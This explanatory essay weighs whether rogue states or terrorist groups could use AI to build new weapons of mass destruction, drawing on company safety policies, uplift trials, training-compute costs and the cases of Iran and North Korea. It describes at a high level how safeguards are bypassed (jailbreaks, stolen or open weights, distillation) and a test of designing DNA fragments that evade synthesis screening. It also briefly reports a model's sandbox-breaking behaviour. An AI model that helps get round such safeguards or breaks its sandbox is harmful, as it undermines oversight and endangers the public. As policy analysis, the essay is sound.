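# Whether rogue states and terrorist groups could obtain AI capable of building new weapons of mass destruction

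## Which actors, weapons and kinds of AI access are in question?

A weapon of mass destruction is a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon able to kill on a large scale. For decades governments have tried to stop such weapons from spreading by controlling materials and equipment and by watching the people who know how to use them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, officials and AI companies have also worried that a general-purpose AI model might supply some of the expertise that a hostile government or a terrorist group lacks. A few large companies build the most capable models, known as frontier AI, and a few governments regulate those companies. Whether that arrangement keeps the models from people who would misuse them depends on the actor, the weapon and the kind of access.

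A rogue state or terrorist group could use AI to build a new weapon of mass destruction only if three conditions hold. An AI capable of helping must exist. The actor must get usable access to it, because a model that refuses every relevant request, or a file that the actor has no computers to run, is of little use. The actor must also have the materials, equipment, practical skill and time to turn the help into a weapon.

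An actor can build a weapon this way only if a capable AI exists, the actor gets access to it, and the actor then succeeds in using it to build the weapon, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 90 per cent sure a capable AI exists, gives a group a 30 per cent chance of getting access to it, and gives that group a 2 per cent chance of ending up with a weapon once it has access. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.02, or about 1 in 185. The analyst would need a separate estimate for each actor, because a state with a weapons laboratory may be much more likely than a lone amateur both to get access and to build a weapon, and an average for all "bad actors" would describe neither.

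All of this assumes that somebody wants such a weapon. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) criticise most writing on AI and these weapons for skipping that point. They spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons experts for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and they conclude that actors have rarely had both the capability and the intent. Even a group that wants mass casualties will usually find conventional weapons easier to get, use and control. Because there are hardly any historical cases of AI in weapons programmes to study, their evidence is expert opinion, gathered before September 2025 and largely from people who advise governments.

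### The actors

Grouping the possible actors by resources is more useful than grouping them by ideology. A lone individual is limited to what one person knows, can buy and can do unnoticed. A terrorist group can pool money, divide the work and survive the loss of a member, though few have approached the scale of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state can use government laboratories, employ scientists and work for years.

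These categories are coarse, and the boundaries between them are unclear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides "resources" into six parts, each with its own scale: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the weapons field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, time from less than a day to more than six months, and organisation from one person or a cluster of two to four up to an institution of a hundred or more. Separate scales make unusual combinations easier to see. A small extremist cell, for example, may have almost no money and no laboratory but include a trained scientist and have plenty of patience. Zhang derived the scales from earlier research on terrorism and hacking, not from cases of AI misuse, so they describe an actor but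 don't forecast what it will do.

Of the six, prior knowledge probably most affects what an AI could add. Zhang follows Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, in dividing actors into three groups. Novices have a general education but no expertise. Sub-experts know the theory of a discipline in depth but have never worked on a weapon. Experts have both the theory and the practice. A novice would need an AI to teach them nearly everything, whereas an expert would want help working faster and drawing on more of the literature.

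AI companies have been vague about which of these people they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by April 2026. OpenAI wrote of "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. xAI wrote only of "terrorists", and three developers did not describe any actor at all for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An outsider who doesn't know which actors a company had in mind can hardly judge its claim that a model is safe enough to release.

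### What makes a state "rogue"

"Rogue state" is a political label with no legal definition. American officials adopted it after the Cold War for hostile governments that they linked to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Clinton administration used it for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea until June 2000, when it switched to the milder "states of concern" (O'Sullivan 2000, *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*), though the older phrase later came back into use. In *Rogue States* (2000), Bowen, a security scholar at King's College London, welcomed its removal. He thought the phrase had "dubious analytical utility" and was a stigma that Washington used to win support for measures against particular governments. Robert Litwak of the Woodrow Wilson Center made a similar complaint in a 2001 newspaper commentary, reproduced in the University of Vermont's *CRITIQUE/ROGUE STATE TALK*.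 He wrote that the label had "no standing in international law" and that officials applied it selectively. Syria, for example, had weapons of mass destruction but was not among the core members.

The nearest thing to an official list of rogue states is the US State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. To add a country, the department must find that its government has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). On 24 August 2026 the department removed Syria after 47 years, leaving Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Watkins, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*, 2026). The list was unchanged in early October. Being on it hampers security assistance, financial transactions and foreign investment.

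The US list of state sponsors of terrorism is a poor guide to which governments might build new weapons. The legal test concerns support for terrorism and does not mention weapons programmes, and diplomacy has influenced which countries are listed. President George W. Bush removed North Korea during negotiations over dismantling its nuclear weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism*. The country's current listing dates from 2017, according to The Center Square, a news service. The list therefore left out North Korea for most of a decade while it was testing nuclear bombs. A government's scientists, laboratories and money are better indicators of what it could do with an AI than its place on the list.

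### Known weapons and new ones

The main obstacles differ among the four kinds of weapon. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which no software can produce. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker must first obtain that material. Chemical weapons need precursor chemicals and industrial equipment. Biological weapons overlap most with ordinary commerce, because the medical and agricultural biotechnology industries use many of the same tools. That overlap is one reason most discussion of AI focuses on biology and company policies describe chemical and biological actors in more detail than nuclear ones. Bajema and Zarka think the emphasis on biology has gone too far and draws attention away from nuclear and chemical risks. Some people would add cyberweapons to the list, but developers usually treat hacking as a separate danger,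 and there is no agreement on whether an attack that kills by disabling a power grid belongs in the same class as a nerve agent.

The distinction between known and new weapons applies to all four kinds, and it matters more for AI than the differences between them. An agent or device is a known weapon if somebody has already made it, and a new one if no one has. A country's first atomic bomb is therefore a known weapon, even though people would ordinarily call it new, because others showed in 1945 that such a bomb works.

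That proof is a large part of why a new weapon is harder to make than a known one. Someone copying a known weapon knows that the goal is reachable and can measure progress against earlier work. The maker of a new one has neither advantage. A candidate that looks good on a screen may fail in the laboratory, and only experiments can show whether it works. Each experiment takes time and materials and risks an accident or detection. A new weapon is also harder for the AI to design. Models learn from existing data, and Bajema and Zarka point out that good data on weapons is scarce, classified or out of reach for most actors. No direct data exists on a weapon that nobody has made, so the model would have to extrapolate beyond what it learned.

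The motive to seek new weapons is weaker too. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that risk analysts overestimate how original malicious actors are. Most terrorists and many states keep to methods they already know work. But a state might want a weapon that existing controls don't cover, or one it could deny having used. These reasons apply mostly to actors with a research programme.

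The safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats novel weapons separately. In the passages that Zhang quotes, the general concern is people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". An AI that could guide a novice through known methods might still be of little use to a team trying to invent a weapon, so evidence that it can do one does not show whether it can do the other.

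### What it means to have access to a model

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. During training, a computer program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers. The finished numbers, called weights, contain everything the model has learned. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, but copying the finished file takes very little. Anyone who has a copy and machines big enough to run it can use the model.

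With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. The company can therefore see what people ask, block accounts, tighten filters or shut the model down. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then inspect the model, and small firms can adapt it and run it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone else. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or take it back. Some arrangements fall in between, such as release to approved users only. Zhang concedes that the two-way split is too simple but still puts the important boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the release is then irreversible.

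Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, check who is opening an account, and monitor use for suspicious patterns. No single measure has proved sufficient, so companies combine them, hoping that one will catch what another misses. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block.

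Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the provider's computers, so they do not apply to a downloaded or stolen copy of a model. Trained refusals are part of the weights and remain in the copy, but someone with enough skill can train them away.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than with the other sources available, such as search engines, textbooks and helpful acquaintances. A model that repeats dangerous facts from a library book provides no uplift to someone who could borrow the book. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same tasks to two comparable groups, one with an AI model and one with only the internet, and comparing the results.

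The size of the uplift depends heavily on the comparison. If an AI raised a group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 (invented figures again), one could truthfully report either a tenfold increase or a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result also depends on who is tested. Zhang argues that two laboratories that test different kinds of people are measuring from different baselines, so their results may not be comparable even when both use the word "uplift". Some authors, including Bajema and Zarka, use "uplift" only for help to unskilled people, and "raising the ceiling" when AI extends what experts can already do. Raising the ceiling is more relevant to new weapons.

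An actor who wants a capable model has four ways to get one:

- It can train a model of its own, or copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on that model's answers, which is called distillation.
- It can use a company's closed model despite the safeguards, by jailbreaking it or by hiding who is asking and why.
- It can steal the weights from the company that holds them.
- It can download an open-weight model.

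The actors with the most choice among these kinds of access are often those who need the help least. Google DeepMind writes in its safety framework, in a passage Zhang quotes, that the low- and medium-resourced actors who stand to gain most from AI help with these weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing a model at the level of an organised hacking group. A state intelligence service might manage the theft, but such a state probably employs chemists and biologists already. In practice, a lone individual or small cell can use only a company's own service or models that are free to download.

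## Can AI already help someone build a new weapon of mass destruction?

Anthropic and OpenAI now act as though their best models could help someone with modest training make a known biological or chemical weapon. As of November 2026, Anthropic holds that its strongest model saves experts time but cannot replace the rare specialists needed to make a new weapon. The largest laboratory trial, which tested novices in 2025, did not show that AI helped them finish the work.

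### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the lines

Both companies name levels of dangerous capability in their safety policies and promise stricter precautions once a model reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report that the company published with the model on 1 September, gives its two levels for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI set out its own in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In paraphrase, the four are:

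- CB-1 (Anthropic, known weapons): the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 (Anthropic, new weapons): the model can stand in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to a new weapon. With it, a well-resourced team could get from design to use without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.
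- High (OpenAI): the model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Critical (OpenAI): the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, goes through the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human help.

CB-1 and High describe nearly the same thing. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the year before ChatGPT, is sensible because if the company compared each model only with the previous one, no single step might ever look large. CB-2 and Critical differ more. On a plain reading, a model that could help an expert invent a weapon but could not replace that expert would meet OpenAI's definition and not Anthropic's.

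Zhang quotes Anthropic's older wording for CB-2, about moderately resourced teams with experts behind them. Version 3.3 of the company's safety policy recently replaced it with a test of whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts it under the heading of an "updated threshold". The new test does look harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best member.

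### Which models have reached them

The new wording was in place by late May 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. In the model card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, that last statement comes close to describing a model past the CB-2 threshold.

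Since then, Anthropic has consistently placed its strongest models at CB-1 but short of CB-2. It has been less consistent about how sure it is that they reach CB-1. At the front of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Further in, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the threshold and that it has "conservatively treated" recent ones as if they did. After reporting the automated tests, it concludes only that the model "may" cross the threshold. The second statement is probably the most accurate, which makes the CB-1 classification more a decision about precautions than a measurement.

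Anthropic has since applied the same label to a less powerful and cheaper line of models. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. It treated the successor, Sonnet 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

The newest model is Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic offers it in two versions, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed with the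 decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it.

OpenAI reached its High level earlier. In June 2025 it warned that successors to its o3 model would probably reach High in biology, and it named "novice uplift" as a main concern (Dataconomy, *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons*, 2025). A month later it applied the label to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution. It first used its Critical level in September 2026, for hacking, with GPT-6 Astra.

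### The trial with novices

Most tests of uplift have been written exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial on biological weapons. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had a Claude model without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people using that model scored about two and a half times as high as the internet group. Nobody in the trial had to carry out a plan, though, and a high-scoring plan may still fail when its writer tries to carry it out.

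*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 volunteers worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without their safety filters.

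The volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The volunteers received only safety training. They had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the number of people who completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

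Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because these numbers are so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the work is hard, but only weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

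The partial results favour the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 per cent that the true effect is above 1. The interval includes the possibility that AI slightly lowers the chance of success. An effect much above two and a half times looks unlikely for these people and these models.

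The volunteers' experience helps to explain the modest effect. When they tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it ordered the right things no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. People who used the AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

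These results all come from models that are now old. The volunteers started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Newer models may well have fixed some of the errors that held people up. Mythos 5.1, for instance, leads on most of Anthropic's and its partners' life-science tests. But the models of 2025 also did very well on biology tests, and the trial's main lesson was that those scores didn't predict what novices could do in a laboratory. Better scores in 2026 therefore can't show whether newer models would help novices more. That would take another trial, and no comparable public trial of a 2026 model seems to exist.

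The trial also cannot show what AI does for trained scientists, because the researchers excluded anyone with much experience. Scientists can notice that an answer is wrong and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. The volunteers also worked alone, on separate tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. A real group would have to obtain its own materials, which would make success harder, but it could also divide the work, continue for longer than eight weeks and use the AI in the evenings. The researchers warn against reading their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

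Eight months before the trial's results appeared, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey had reached a more alarming conclusion for RAND, an American research institute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they judged that three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. They also disputed that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, and cited the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself to make explosives before his attacks in 2011. Their evidence was the quality of the models' answers, which nobody tested in a laboratory. When Hong and colleagues later gave stronger models to people who had to do the laboratory work, about 95 per cent of them failed to finish. That result counts against Brent and McKelvey's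 claim that good written guidance is nearly enough, although a determined attacker would have more time and motivation than a paid student volunteer.

### What the models add for trained scientists

Building a new weapon of mass destruction takes expertise, and most of the evidence on whether AI can help experts do it comes from Anthropic. The company asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to work on catastrophic attack scenarios with its model Mythos 5.1, mostly using a version without safeguards. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4. The reviewers praised the model's command of the literature and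 its logistical planning, and rated the resulting scenarios largely feasible.

Reviewers criticised the model's judgement. Anthropic reports that the model's first plans were optimistic and that it dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it, when it readily changed its answer. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them forward. These weaknesses are serious for a new weapon, because there is no earlier work to check answers against.

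Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try using the model to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. It helped a lot in choosing and refining an approach, but the company's assessors rated the plans as only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the practical steps. The fellows found they had to rely on their own expertise to get anything useful from the model.

The most worrying result came from an exercise in which Frontier Design Group, a contractor, gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each worked with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' teams, and the best generalist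 team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, and in this case it largely did. However, there were only five teams, they wrote research plans without testing them, and the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used larger groups on two other topics, viruses that infect bacteria and rare-earth metals. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again described subtle and pervasive failures of judgement, such as overrating how new a small variation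 was. AI seems to be speeding up scientists' planning much more than it is improving their plans.

Specialised models have gone further in one narrow area. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described viruses whose entire genetic sequences an AI had written, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The researchers used models trained on DNA instead of text, based the designs on a small, very well-studied bacteriophage, and tested about 300 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, and some of those grew faster than the natural virus.

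This was the first time anyone had shown an AI writing a complete working virus, so it answers the objection that an AI can only repeat what already exists. It is less clear how much it implies about weapons. More than nine in ten designs failed, and skilled people had to run experiments to find the ones that worked. The models' developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the main training data. Designing a virus that copies itself in a dish of bacteria is also far simpler than designing one that spreads between people and makes them ill, and nobody has a quick and safe test for the second kind.

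### Chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons

Developers have published much less about chemistry than biology. All the automated tests in the Mythos 5.1 card concern biology, so Anthropic relied on three chemistry experts to assess the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared that help to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third scored it 0. With so few experts and such strong disagreement, the company had little basis for a confident answer either way.

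Designing a new toxic chemical on a computer has for some time been easier than the other steps in building a chemical weapon. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a thought experiment in which the researchers used their own company's drug-design software to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed some 40,000 that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and compounds that the researchers did not find in public databases. They made none of them, and a predicted score doesn't prove that a substance is stable, can be produced or would work as a weapon. The software was not a chatbot, and its users were professional chemists. A general-purpose model might help with all the steps after the list of candidates, and Anthropic's experts are split over that kind of help.

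Knowledge was never the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years, without AI, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no uranium or plutonium. A government that already has the material might use a modern AI model to speed up its engineering, but a terrorist group with a perfect design would still lack the material to build the bomb.

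Outsiders can't easily check how much AI helps with nuclear work. Anthropic has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons to match CB-1 and CB-2. The closest is a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the research of top teams in fields such as energy and weapons development, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, has tested the company's models for nuclear risks, but Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4 card that it does not publish the results. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it means the public case for calling the nuclear risk small rests on the scarcity of nuclear material, not on model tests.

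Cyberweapons, by contrast, don't require anyone to turn an AI's advice into a physical object, because the AI can write the weapon itself, though it is debatable whether they count as weapons of mass destruction at all. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a high-level goal alone. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High, one level lower. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 3 September it confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

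Anthropic has not rated Mythos 5.2 at its own top level for hacking, which requires fully autonomous operations that develop new attacks and adapt to stay inside a system. This does not show that Astra is better at hacking, because the two companies' definitions differ. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software flaws in a test that Anthropic designed, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

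Hacking is the only field in which a developer has declared that its model can create new means of attack by itself. Whether such an attack could kill as many people as a biological or nuclear weapon depends more on what the attacked systems control than on how sophisticated the attack is.

### Do the companies overstate the danger?

Sceptics can point first to the Hong trial, in which the people who supposedly gain most from AI got no measurable advantage in finishing the work, even with the companies' filters off. The expert tests suggest a reason. Models make confident mistakes, and the people who need the most help are the least able to recognise them. The case that AI can help build new weapons looks weaker still, since the models rarely produce original ideas, which the scarcity of good weapons data noted by Bajema and Zarka would partly explain. And when Anthropic places a model at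 CB-1, it does so as a precaution, not because it has seen anyone succeed.

The evidence behind the companies' judgements is also thin. MCNAIR, in a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations by people. Such ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a few reviewers can disagree as widely as the three chemists did. This criticism doesn't favour the sceptics, because if Anthropic can't measure uplift well, it may have underestimated the danger just as easily as overestimated it.

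Some of the automated tests have a similar problem. In one, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' order checks and still assemble into a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic has little faith in the score and plans to drop the test, because the automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and pass others that would not.

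The better reply to the sceptics is that they are mostly arguing about novices. For a state laboratory or a group with trained members, the relevant evidence is that experts save time with AI, that generalists came close to specialists on a planning task, and that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards would significantly help well-resourced attackers. Some trained people have apparently tried to get this kind of help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The announcement does not establish that the model got anyone closer to a weapon.

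Sceptics and worriers disagree most about how much AI's speed matters. A tool that reads papers quickly but misjudges what is original will not supply the brilliant insight a new weapon might need. But if the weapon needs years of mostly failed attempts, a tool that cuts three weeks of planning to two days lets a competent team make more of them, and the team's own experts can throw out the bad ideas. Most laboratory research is closer to the second case, but planning is often a small part of the work, and AI does much less to shorten the experiments. Mowshowitz thinks the small step to Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have crossed the line. He is less sure that tests of this kind would give any warning before a later model does, because each new model scores a little higher than the last and Anthropic has not published the score at which it would change its mind.

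## Could a rogue state or terrorist group train such an AI itself?

If a rogue state or terrorist group trained its own model, no company could refuse its requests or close its account. But training a frontier model takes so many chips that neither Iran nor North Korea seems close to being able to do it, and terrorist groups are even further away. Copying some of a stronger model's abilities costs much less, and Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this.

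### What a frontier training run takes

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and computer code. They then train it on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks. Both stages require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, so researchers measure the size of a training run by counting these operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

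Developers do this work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that make many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of that period, manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed and that the run lasts 100 days:

- One chip does 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁴, operations a second.
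- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so in that time one chip does about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations.
- The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.46 × 10²¹, or about 145,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train, or about 102,500 chips running for 100 days. This figure is lower because it implies that the chips ran at about 56 per cent of their top speed, rather than 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, a developer that spread the work over a year would need about 40,000 chips.

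The chips also need very fast connections to one another, because they all adjust the same model and must constantly exchange results. A country with 145,000 chips scattered among its universities and ministries could not simply pool them.

Electricity is the next requirement. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the equipment and cooling around it more than double that. Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run, an average of about 130 megawatts for 100 days.

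Epoch AI puts the cost at $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly the price of renting the chips, which a government under sanctions can't do openly. Building its own data centre would cost many times more. According to Epoch AI, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 a chip. At that rate, 145,000 chips would cost about $7 billion. Neither the $490 million nor the $7 billion includes the experiments and failed attempts before a successful run.

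Skilled people are harder to count. With 100,000 chips running, some are always breaking down, and engineers have to keep the run going and notice when the training itself has gone wrong. Published research explains much of the theory, but much of the skill has to be learned by doing, as in laboratory work. Few people have trained a model at full scale, and most of them work for a handful of companies.

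All this would buy a model from the middle of 2025, the generation that Hong and colleagues' volunteers used. But the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, the largest training runs of mid-2026 took about five times as many operations as Grok 4's.

### What Iran and North Korea have

Iran has published more about its computers than North Korea has. In 2021 it opened a supercomputer called Simorgh at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's *Iran inaugurates national “Simorgh” supercomputer* gives its planned speed on AI work as 30 petaflops, which about 30 H100 chips would match. At 40 per cent use, Simorgh would need about 1,300 years to complete Grok 4's training run. Its builders hoped eventually to make it up to ten times as fast, but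 even then it would need about 130 years. HPCwire (2021) reported that the machine cost only about $4.5 million and that Iran's state news agency acknowledged some of the hardware came from abroad.

Iran has bought more chips since then, but there seems to be no public count of them. In April 2025 Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, told parliament that his office had spent a considerable part of its resources on GPUs, according to the state media report *Iran making heavy investment in buying GPUs*. That August he promised a "GPU farm" by October, according to the Iranian news agency ANA's report *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025).

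Iran's budget gives a rough idea of what it could afford. Officials spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but had earmarked only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). The article also reported that Iranian buyers pay three times the world price for chips on grey markets. Assuming an H100 chip costs $30,000 elsewhere, Iran would pay $90,000, and the whole $115 million would buy about 1,300. Those chips would take about 30 years to complete Grok 4's training run. The armed forces may have money of their own, but Iran would have to spend many times the $115 million to come close to matching that run.

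Iran has a better supply of researchers than of chips. It ranks fifteenth in the world for AI research publications on one international index, although many young specialists are leaving. Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the Middle East Institute, told The National that the country also lacks the steady electricity, modern grid and cooling that large data centres require. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and a data centre drawing more than 100 megawatts would be an easy target that Iran would struggle to hide.

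*AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by Recorded Future, a company that tracks security threats, concludes that sanctions and isolation have severely constrained Iran's AI plans. It also describes hackers linked to Iran using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which suggests that the Iranian government has no AI of its own that they prefer.

There is no comparable figure for North Korea, only partial evidence. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a survey by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, reports that the government set up an AI research institute in 2013 and that many universities have added AI programmes since 2018. The two projects it examines most closely, on arranging fuel in a nuclear reactor and on simulating artillery battles, probably needed little computing power. According to crypto.news, a South Korean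 state institute believes that North Korean researchers use banned consumer graphics cards. Cards like these can train small models, such as those for recognising speech or faces.

North Korea may now be getting better chips. *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (Daily NK, January 2026) described state agencies ordering top-of-the-line GPUs through trading companies, which smuggle them over the Chinese border. Daily NK, a Seoul news organisation, relied on one unnamed source in China and gave no quantities. The report is plausible, but the number of chips could be a dozen or several thousand.

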